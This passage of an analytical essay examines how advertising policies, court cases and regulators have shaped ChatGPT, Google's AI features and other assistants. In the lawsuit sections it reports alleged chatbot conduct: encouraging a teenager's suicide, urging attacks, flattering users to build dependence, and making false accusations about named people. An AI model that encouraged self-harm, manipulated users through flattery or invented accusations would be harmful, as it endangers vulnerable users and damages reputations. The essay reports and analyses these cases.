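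OpenAI has separate rules about who can advertise. It approves health and finance companies case by case, mostly in the United States, and may ask for proof of a licence. The health categories it will consider include hospitals, dental services, health insurance, dietary supplements and medical tests. It rejects experimental treatments and supplements with unsupported health claims. In finance, it will consider banks, credit cards and mortgages but not debt settlement or credit repair. In early August its policy barred ads for legal advice, but before the end of the month it allowed them from licensed professionals in the United States.

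Approval of this kind resembles the pharmacy certification that Google adopted while under investigation. OpenAI excluded most regulated products at first and has gradually allowed more of them, whereas Google allowed the pharmacies and later had to remove them.

The best figures on how often ads appear come from SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. On 23 July 2026 it collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States across 20 subject areas. Ads appeared on 12,974 responses, or 25.94%. In healthcare the rate was 28.69%, compared with 2.64% in a separate SE Ranking study of Google's AI Mode, a version of Google Search that answers in generated text.

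Search Engine Journal explained why the healthcare figure isn't evidence that OpenAI was breaking its own rules. SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose and sorted them by subject, but did not publish them. A question about where to buy a blood pressure monitor could count as healthcare without being a personal health conversation. The same problem affects the 28.76% rate for news and politics, where many of the prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions.

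The comparison with Google is even weaker. For AI Mode, SE Ranking used different queries, chosen because they were likely to trigger Google text ads, and collected the results 23 days earlier. Its AI Mode healthcare sample contained only 91 ads.

SE Ranking also found that 14.35% of ad appearances in ChatGPT were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one. The share was 2.6% for pets and 54.2% for news and politics. If these figures are right, a fair number of ChatGPT ads lack the close match to a request that makes search ads comparatively safe for advertisers.

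### What advertisers have asked for

Many of OpenAI's exclusions exist for advertisers' benefit. OpenAI lists "brand unsafe" subjects separately from the sensitive personal situations described above. The list includes armed conflict, disasters, gambling, weapons, political campaigning, contentious debates about identity, and conversations centered on profanity.

Advertisers had said they were cautious. In a survey by YouGov and Integral Ad Science (IAS), a company that checks where ads appear, 28% of American ad buyers said they would advertise in AI-generated content only if it was safe for their brand, 2% said they would not do so at all, and 61% were excited to do so, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad exclusions give brands safeguards as targeting gaps persist*. IAS profits from such worries, so it has an interest in finding them, though the result is not surprising.

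On 5 October OpenAI responded with more controls. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a visual ad format and new ways to understand brand suitability. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI was developing pilots with IAS and its rival DoubleVerify, and it let qualifying advertisers list "negative phrases" to avoid.

IAS said the same day that its reporting was already running with a select group of advertisers. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) points out that IAS did not give the pilot's size, start date or method. IAS's chief executive spoke of assessing OpenAI's safeguards across a range of "scenarios" while protecting the privacy of real conversations. This suggests that IAS tests with invented conversations, which could show how well the safeguards usually work but not where a particular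 ad appeared.

### Assistants without ads

Anthropic has decided to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users haven't asked for. It makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to notice that the user might buy something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answer would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend with its assistant, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI disputes this on its help page, saying it does not optimise for time spent.

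Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company ran Super Bowl commercials implicitly contrasting Claude with ChatGPT. Anthropic has also left open the possibility of revisiting the decision, and promised to explain its reasons if it needs to do so. Still, its position shows that advertising is not inevitable for an assistant, at least for a company with enough paying customers.

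Other companies' policies fall between these two. The table gives their documented positions as of May 2026, taken from *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026).

| Service | Paid ads | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the free and Go plans | Below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Below the answer, with a line linking the ad to the conversation |
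| Google AI Overviews | Yes | Above or below the overview, and inside it in some markets |
| Perplexity | No paid places in product listings | Software ranks the products |
| Meta AI | None disclosed in the chat | Chats may help target ads on Meta's other services |
| Claude | No | None |

### Have ads changed what ChatGPT refuses?

In the documented connection between refusals and ads, the refusal rules shape the ad rules. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations that violate its usage policies, so it won't advertise beside a request that ChatGPT ought to refuse. Advertisers would have changed refusals only if ChatGPT declined to discuss a subject because the subject put advertisers off.

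Nothing in OpenAI's ad policies suggests that advertisers have restricted what ChatGPT will discuss. The changes OpenAI lists from March to November 2026 concern where ads can appear, which ads it accepts and who can buy them. Its list of subjects unsuitable for ads is also much broader than what an assistant would normally refuse to discuss. OpenAI evidently expects people to keep talking to ChatGPT about wars and bereavements, but without ads. Not showing an ad satisfies the advertiser, so OpenAI has little need to withhold the answer as well.

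Advertising could make AI assistants either more restrictive or more permissive. A company that depends on ads might steer its assistant away from subjects that bring in no ad revenue. But refusals may not bring in revenue either, and users who get too many of them may leave. In the pharmacy case, advertising money made a company more permissive than it should have been.

Qiu and Mei offer a way to make the question precise. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

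P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The term do(π) means that someone has intervened for commercial reasons, and do(∅) means that nobody has. The formula measures how much the intervention raises the probability that the assistant recommends the product. If x is a refusal instead, it measures the effect of ads on refusals.

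Researchers could fairly easily estimate part of that effect by sending the same prompts from free accounts with and without ads and comparing the refusals. OpenAI lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features. But if OpenAI had trained the model itself to suit advertisers, this test would miss the change because both accounts would get the same cautious answers. Comparing refusals before and after ads began in February 2026 might reveal it, although OpenAI changes its models for many other reasons. For example, the new refusals on medication abortion that Dai, Lurie and colleagues detected appeared five months before the ads.

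SE Ranking's count doesn't help here because it covered ads, not refusals. The remaining evidence is mostly OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape or rank its answers, and that ChatGPT can't see the ads by default. If true, these claims rule out an advertiser tampering with a particular answer, but they don't rule out OpenAI considering advertisers when it decides how to train the model.

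OpenAI's critics mostly doubt that the separation will last. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first ads looked fairly harmless and compared them to Google's launch 25 years earlier. But Battelle also noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying ads, and he expected the system to become far more sophisticated. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights was also sceptical, because technology companies have often put advertising revenue ahead of ethics.

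Battelle was right about the new formats. In October OpenAI announced a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. It also now considers advertisers' bids when choosing ads, whereas in February it said it would choose the ad most relevant to the chat. These changes don't show that ads have influenced an answer, but they do show how quickly the advertising around the answers can change.

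Users might not notice if the separation broke down. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which people often failed to detect ads woven into a chatbot's answers and sometimes found those answers at least as helpful as ones without ads. As of May 2026, they knew of no public documentation of a working system that auctioned ad placements within generated text. Labels, the FTC's remedy for search, would be harder to apply to a sentence that slightly favours one product or an answer that leaves out a competitor.

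In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. This is the nearest OpenAI has come to letting advertisers influence what an assistant will discuss. A meal-kit company would presumably prefer its agent not to recommend a rival's cheaper boxes, and might want it to decline questions about them altogether. The user would at least have chosen to talk to the company's agent, and could go back and ask ChatGPT instead.

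## What have lawsuits changed?

American judges refused to tell search companies how to rank pages, but copyright law led those companies to delist huge numbers of them. Courts have given AI companies fewer clear answers. People have sued AI companies over false accusations, suicides and killings. The companies have changed their products while those suits were pending, but judges ordered very few of the changes.

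### Ranking as opinion

Search King, an Oklahoma company, arranged paid links on other people's websites and charged partly according to each site's PageRank, the score Google gave a page based on the links to it. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank of Search King's own site. Search King sued for interference with its contracts, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2003, even though Google had acted deliberately. The judge held that a PageRank is an opinion about a page's importance, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects it because nobody can prove such an opinion false.

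Langdon v. Google (2007) concerned a man with two political websites, one attacking North Carolina officials and the other attacking the Chinese government. He asked a federal court in Delaware to make Google, Yahoo and Microsoft carry his ads and rank his sites prominently. The judge refused because such an order would have forced the companies to speak. Section 230 also protected their decisions to leave out material they found objectionable.

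In Zhang v. Baidu (2014), New York writers who supported democracy in China accused Baidu, the Chinese search company, of hiding their work from American users on behalf of the Chinese government. The judge dismissed the case, comparing Baidu to a newspaper editor choosing which political views to print. The result is uncomfortable because the principle that lets Google demote a spammer also lets a company suppress a government's critics.

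These were all trial court decisions, which don't bind other judges, and the judge in Zhang limited the ruling to the facts alleged. But they left the owner of a demoted site with little hope of winning in an American court on free-speech or contract grounds. They made curation legally safe but didn't require it. That safety probably made it easier for Google to introduce changes like Panda, which caused some sites to lose much of their traffic.

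### Delisting on complaint

Copyright was the big exception to this freedom, because it comes under the notice-and-takedown system of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act instead of Section 230. A complainant can request removal without going to court first, but has to identify the work and the offending page, and declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.

A search engine has a reason to remove a link whenever a complaint looks plausible, because it may lose its legal protection if it wrongly keeps the link, and a wrongful removal loses only one result out of billions. In 2002 the Church of Scientology used such complaints to get pages from a critic's website removed from Google. After an outcry, Google restored the site's home page and began sending copies of complaints to the archive now called Lumen.

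Copyright holders then asked Google to remove far more pages. In August 2012 Google said it had received complaints about 4.3 million web addresses in the previous 30 days and would start using valid complaints as a reason to demote whole sites. By late 2025 the total in Google's transparency report was roughly 15 billion addresses. That total includes duplicate requests and pages that were never in Google's index, so fewer pages actually disappeared from results.

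Some of the complaints are fraudulent. In 2023 Google sued two people, accusing them of filing false copyright notices against more than 100,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to competing businesses.

Copyright is the clearest case of the law changing what search engines show, and the change came mostly without trials. Search engines faced a threat of liability that they could easily avoid by delisting the pages named in complaints. AI companies have no close equivalent for their assistants' answers. A complaint about a false sentence from ChatGPT doesn't identify a page that OpenAI could delist, and OpenAI may not be able to trace the sentence to one passage in the training data.

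### Equustek and the worldwide order

Equustek, a small manufacturer of networking equipment in British Columbia, accused its former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own and then using stolen designs to make a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and went on selling online from an unknown location. So Equustek turned to Google, which had done nothing wrong but was sending customers to Datalink.

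Google removed 345 links from its Canadian site. Datalink moved its goods to new pages, and anyone could still find the old pages through Google's sites for other countries. In June 2014 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

Google objected that a Canadian court shouldn't decide what people in other countries can find. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, 7–2, in June 2017. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order confined to Canada would have done little to stop the harm. The majority also doubted that delisting a seller of stolen designs would offend other countries' ideas of free speech, and said Google could ask for the order to be changed if complying would break a foreign law.

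Google then sued Equustek in California. In November 2017 a federal judge there blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, because the order treated Google as the publisher of Datalink's pages and Section 230 forbids that. Equustek didn't defend the case. Google cited the ruling when it asked the British Columbia court to lift or alter its order, but the court refused in April 2018. The American judge had held that Canada couldn't force Google to delist the sites in the United States, but not that American law forbade Google to delist them.

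The two countries never resolved their disagreement. Canadian judges can still order worldwide delisting, and Google can still ask an American judge not to enforce it. An AI company could face the same conflict with fewer options. It can limit a filter or a set of search results to one country, but a model trained not to repeat an accusation will probably avoid it everywhere.

### When Google chose the words

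In most of these cases, someone other than the search company wrote the disputed words. Autocomplete was an exception, and German courts ruled on it long before ChatGPT existed.

A businessman who sold food supplements and cosmetics found that Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" when people typed his name. He said he had no connection with Scientology, nobody was investigating him for fraud, and no page in the results showed otherwise. Google argued that the suggestions only reflected what other people had searched for. Two lower courts sided with Google, but in May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, overturned their decision.

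The judges held that a reader could take the suggestions as a claim that the man was connected to Scientology or fraud. They also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's software had put the words together. But Google had no duty to check suggestions in advance, and became liable only if it failed to act after learning that one violated somebody's rights.

This is much like notice and takedown, applied to words the search engine produced. Google's current rules also prohibit suggestions that make unsupported accusations of serious wrongdoing. But those rules apply far outside Germany, and the ruling may have had little to do with them.

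AI Overviews have brought the issue back. In 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

American law offers no such compromise for generated text. If Section 230 applies to it, an AI company can usually ignore complaints about false answers without legal risk. If it doesn't, the company has to defend them under ordinary law. Two lawyers, Gray and Block, in *Beyond the Search Bar*, argue that it doesn't apply to AI search. Their argument, which extends easily to assistants, has roughly this form:

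1. Section 230 protects a service only against claims that treat it as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided.
2. A service that is responsible for creating or developing information, even in part, counts as a provider of that information.
3. When an AI model writes a new sentence, the company that runs it is at least partly responsible for creating the sentence.
4. So Section 230 doesn't protect the company against claims over that sentence.

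The first premise closely follows the text of the law, and I know of no serious dispute about it.

The second also comes from the statute. Almost any service helps to "develop" what it displays in some sense, so courts read it narrowly and ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, lost its protection for listings it filtered by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, because it had chosen those criteria itself.

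Gray and Block defend the third premise with the example of an AI Overview that recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical article in *The Onion*, which a company that makes software for the oil industry had reposted. Neither publisher was giving medical advice. The text became dangerous only when Google's model removed the signs that it was a joke, so a person who followed the advice could sue only Google, whereas the victim in an ordinary Section 230 case can at least sue the original author.

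The best argument for giving AI models the protection courts already give search engines is that both only rearrange what other people have written, automatically and at a user's request. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase, a man complained that Google's excerpt from a legal document put the words "indecency with a child" next to his name. The document listed his lawsuit right after an unrelated criminal case, and Google's software ran the two together. A federal appeals court still held that Section 230 protected Google. If a search engine is protected when it creates a false impression by cutting text, it's fair to ask why it should lose that protection when it paraphrases the text.

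Gray and Block answer that the court relied on Google having added nothing to the text, whereas an AI Overview consists of new sentences. This seems right for a statement the model has made up. The case for protecting the company is much stronger when its assistant accurately repeats a false accusation from a newspaper, because the newspaper made the accusation and the victim can sue it. Courts could reasonably protect accurate summaries but not made-up statements, although they would then have to examine the sources behind each disputed answer.

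AI companies also have trouble combining the two defenses Google used in Langdon, Section 230 and the First Amendment. A company wants to call the output its own speech when it uses the First Amendment, but someone else's when it uses Section 230. In Anderson v. TikTok, which Gray and Block discuss, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expressive activity.

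Section 230 still strongly protects companies when other people made the harmful material. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while offering fraudulent cryptocurrency apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs can amend their complaint. A similar claim about ChatGPT would be harder to dismiss under Section 230, since OpenAI made the product it called safe.

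### False accusations

OpenAI won the first major American defamation case over a chatbot without needing Section 230. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT wrongly said the group had accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company before trial, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any harm.

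Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It says that AI Overviews showed people the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Its claim is stronger than Walters's in at least one respect, because Walters had no comparable losses. The case was still pending in late 2025.

Judges have since let other claims against Google go forward. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. The judge mentioned "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary defamation rules at this early stage. She also declined to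 rule out Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately biased the chatbot against him. Starbuck said he learned of this bias from the chatbot itself, which is weak evidence because chatbots often give false accounts of how they work.

James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI litigation. Google had pointed to its notice that AI "may include mistakes", the kind of warning that helped OpenAI against Walters. The judge found that the parties disagreed over whether the notice had appeared.

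Keene has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He says that he first complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologised, and that false claims continued until late September 2026. If that argument succeeds, American law could end up close to the German rule on autocomplete, and a company that does too little about a complaint would face a serious risk of liability.

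Such a rule would put pressure on companies to block names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it had to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. Google hides particular pages from searches for a person's name under Europe's right to be forgotten. OpenAI's filter was cruder, because it also blocked true statements and answers about other people with the same name.

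### Deaths and self-harm

Defamation suits usually concern a few false sentences, while the suits over deaths concern conversations that went on for months. The families in those suits mostly argue that the companies sold a defective product, which lets them challenge the product's whole design, including how it encourages people to keep talking.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbot characters. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared to accept that the output was speech at that stage of the case.

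The judge also let Garcia treat the app as a product, a point that George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) singles out. This applied to faults in the app's design, such as a failure to check ages, but not to the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no higher court reviewed these rulings.

The free-speech issue remains open. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that even if a chatbot's output is speech, the Constitution doesn't necessarily protect it. For instance, some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

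Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such case against OpenAI in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

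In an amended complaint, the Raines also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on refusal. They said OpenAI had originally told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told them to keep the conversation going. The allegation would be damaging if true, but the older rule was not necessarily safer. A flat refusal may leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to, whereas safe completions could include repeated encouragement to get help.

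OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had been at risk for years before using ChatGPT. It also argued that he had misused the product and that Section 230 barred the family's claims, according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (2025). A jury would have to weigh ChatGPT's warnings against any dangerous help it also gave.

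On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one court could manage them together (Murphy, *Order Re*, 2026). The lawyers described eight of these suits when they asked for coordination. Five of the eight involved deaths, but only two of the people who died were minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), so parental controls could not have helped the others who died.

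Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years. On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. One of them is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

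Other courts could reach different answers. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, even though a state case over the mother's death was already under way. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that Google faces a suit from a father who says its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass attack and later to kill himself.

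On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states also sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of promising safety that its products didn't provide. Their examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also say OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT. More refusals would address only part of this, because an assistant that declined every question about suicide could still flatter its users.

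### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

Companies changed their products after several of these suits, but the evidence of a connection varies a lot.

| Change | Earlier suit or threat | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stopped at certain names, as users noticed in late 2024 | Hood's threat to sue in 2023 | His name was among them; OpenAI did not publicly explain its inclusion |
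| Character.AI added suicide-prevention messages in October 2024 | Garcia | The company announced them within about a day of the suit |
| Meta took on Starbuck as an adviser on political bias in AI in August 2025 | Starbuck v. Meta | The two sides agreed to it when they settled |
| ChatGPT gained parental controls in September 2025 | Raine | OpenAI promised them on the day of the suit |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 | Garcia and similar suits | The company cited regulators' questions and news reports |
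| OpenAI kept one user's account suspended in April 2026 | A woman's suit over alleged stalking | A judge ordered it |

Only the last of these changes came from a court order. A woman sued a day after OpenAI suspended her former boyfriend's account, saying he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. The judge told OpenAI to keep the account suspended and hand over copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order restricted one person's access without changing how ChatGPT answers other users.

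It is harder to tell whether a lawsuit led to the parental controls. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards, admitting that they could become less reliable in long conversations. It said it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but did so sooner because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. That is fairly good evidence that those cases affected the post's timing. It is weaker evidence that the suit produced the controls, because OpenAI could hardly have designed them that day, and press coverage of the same deaths would have put pressure on it anyway.

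Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s was the most drastic of these changes. It came a year after Garcia sued, when legislators were also considering child-safety laws for chatbots, so her suit was at most one cause among several. The company withdrew these chats from all under-18s, including those who had used them harmlessly, rather than trying to work out which conversations were dangerous.

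## What have governments and regulators changed?

Laws have influenced search results for about as long as lawsuits have, often without a trial. By October 2002, Google was leaving some websites out of its French and German results while still listing them on google.com. Both countries had laws against inciting racial hatred and treated Holocaust denial as a crime.

### Different results in different countries

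In *Localized Google search result exclusions*, Zittrain and Edelman, colleagues at Harvard, compared how many pages Google reported for each of several thousand sites on google.com, google.fr and google.de. They chose sites that were likely to be controversial, mostly white supremacist ones. On google.fr, 113 sites were missing in whole or in part. Of those, 65 were also missing from google.de, and no site was missing only there. Zittrain and Edelman checked only sites they already suspected, so the true numbers may have been higher.

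The filter was crude. Pages with a port number in the address (a technical suffix that most people never type) still got past it, which suggests that Google removed the sites at the very end of an ordinary search. Google's stored copies of the excluded pages also stayed available. Some of the missing sites had no obvious connection with Nazism, including a fundamentalist Christian anti-abortion site mentioned by Out-Law, a legal news service. Perhaps new owners had taken over old domain names and Google hadn't updated its list.

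Google confirmed that it had excluded the sites to avoid legal liability, but it hadn't told searchers. A German who searched for Stormfront, an American neo-Nazi site, didn't see the three pages that came first on google.com. Edelman complained in *Google Filters Sites in France and Germany* that Google presented the results "as if nothing happened", and he suggested to CBS News that Google put a placeholder where a result was missing. Google already sent copyright complaints to a public archive, but its terms of service didn't mention removals for governments.

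This arrangement let Google satisfy two governments without changing anything for the rest of the world. It wasn't very effective censorship, since anyone in Berlin could use google.com instead. But Google still handles many legal removals this way, and governments now request them in bulk. IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026) reports that Indian agencies and courts sent Google 4,006 requests covering 65,091 items in the first half of 2026. Google removed about a third of the items. Only a small share of the requests can have concerned search, because 3,399 of them were about YouTube.

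### Censorship as the price of entry

Google had to filter its results to run a local service in China. The Chinese government had temporarily blocked google.com in 2002, and afterwards the site was slow and often unavailable. In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, a local version that left out material the government objected to. Google (2010) recalled believing that more access to information for people in China "outweighed our discomfort in agreeing to censor some results".

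Some sensitive queries on google.cn returned nothing. Others returned a filtered list with a notice that local law had kept some results off the page, according to the Internet Governance Project. A Chinese searcher in 2006 therefore knew more about the filtering than a German searcher had in 2002. Google also ran computers inside China that tried to open foreign websites, and it added any that the national firewall blocked to its own blacklist.

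The agreement lasted four years. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it and more than twenty other American companies, and that someone had been reading the email of dozens of human rights activists. It also complained of growing limits on online speech over the previous year. On 22 March it stopped filtering and redirected google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site. Google (2010) wrote that the Chinese government had made clear in talks that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". China then began to block results from Hong Kong and said that Google had "violated its written promise", according to JURIST's *Google stops censoring China search results after legal dispute* (2010).

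Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about 36% in August 2009 to under 2% in November 2013. Baidu, the market leader, said Google was leaving for financial reasons, and Google did have less to lose in China than in a country it dominated. Google may later have reconsidered, because in 2018 The Intercept, an American news site, revealed that it was building a censored search app for China called Dragonfly. Google dropped the project after employees objected.

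Google's withdrawal meant it no longer had to censor results, but it didn't give people in Beijing freer ones. Most of them used Baidu, which also filtered. A government with a large market and a willing local competitor can get the filtering it wants even if a foreign company refuses. The pattern is the same for AI assistants. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and people there use assistants run by Chinese companies.

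### Google as a judge of privacy

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a complaint from Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man. A search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to pay social security debts, which he had long since settled. The court held that he could ask Google to stop showing the notices in searches for his name, though the newspaper could keep them online. The ruling gave everyone else in the EU the same right.

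Google has to delist a page from searches on a person's name if the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". As a rule, the person's privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding the page, unless the public has a particular reason to see it, such as the person's role in public life (IP-Watch, *The right to be forgotten balancing conflicting rights*, 2014). The CJEU declined to give a single test for balancing these interests (Privacy International, *Explaining The CJEU's 'Right To Be Forgotten' Ruling*), so Google had to develop its own, with some help from European privacy regulators' guidelines.

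Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* gives examples of the company's decisions. An Austrian asked Google to delist 12 pages about legal proceedings, later dropped, over prohibited nationalist lyrics on a flyer for a fraternity event. Google delisted all of them because he had been a student at the time and wasn't active in politics. A Bulgarian politician asked it to delist 11 pages that discussed allegedly illegal professional conduct and the politician's sexual orientation. Google kept all of them because of the politician's current public role. A judge might well have considered the allegations and the politician's sexual orientation separately, although the politician had already disclosed that orientation in a book.

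By mid-February 2025 Google had received 1,728,375 requests to delist about 6.8 million web addresses. It had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had finished reviewing. Around nine in ten requests came from private individuals.

Removal requests have become more frequent. Google received about 177,000 in all of 2024, going by its weekly totals, and 246,600 between January and mid-October 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google* (2026). The newer requests were smaller on average, covering 729,000 addresses in total compared with about 814,000 in 2024.

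As with copyright complaints, Google has an incentive to grant every request. The nearly even split between approvals and refusals suggests that it has at least partly resisted doing so. It is harder to tell whether its decisions are good. Applicants can appeal against a refusal, but searchers who never see a page don't know there is a decision to challenge. Google says it reviews requests manually, but a Milan court found that it relied too heavily on standardised, automated replies and ordered it to overhaul the process, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*.

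The right to be forgotten is difficult to apply to an AI assistant, because there may be no page to delist. The closest equivalent so far is the crude filter that made ChatGPT stop when it reached certain names. Robert Szustkowski, who leads a European initiative to widen the right, wants new rules that protect people's reputations on AI platforms. Rzeczpospolita reports that the European Commission has told him it will include his proposals in its analysis of how EU privacy law works.

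Privacy regulators have forced OpenAI to make some changes. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy, like China, had set conditions for operating there, but Italy's were much milder because they didn't restrict the subjects ChatGPT could discuss.

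### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category that already included Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had four months to prepare for the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the Digital Services Act (DSA) threshold for search engines (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that ChatGPT could qualify, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches "in principle, all websites" and ChatGPT was about to get access to the web. OpenAI has insisted that ChatGPT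 is a "super assistant" and not a search engine while lobbying for access to search indexes, as Çetin and colleagues point out. But in its DSA transparency reports, OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

ChatGPT often answers without searching. If someone in Lisbon asks for the normal range of a liver test, the answer might be based on web pages or only on what the model learned in training. An answer based on web pages clearly comes from the search engine that the Commission designated, but one based only on training may not, and the user may not notice the difference. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" for this reason.

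According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. They think ordinary chat might still be included, because the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system.

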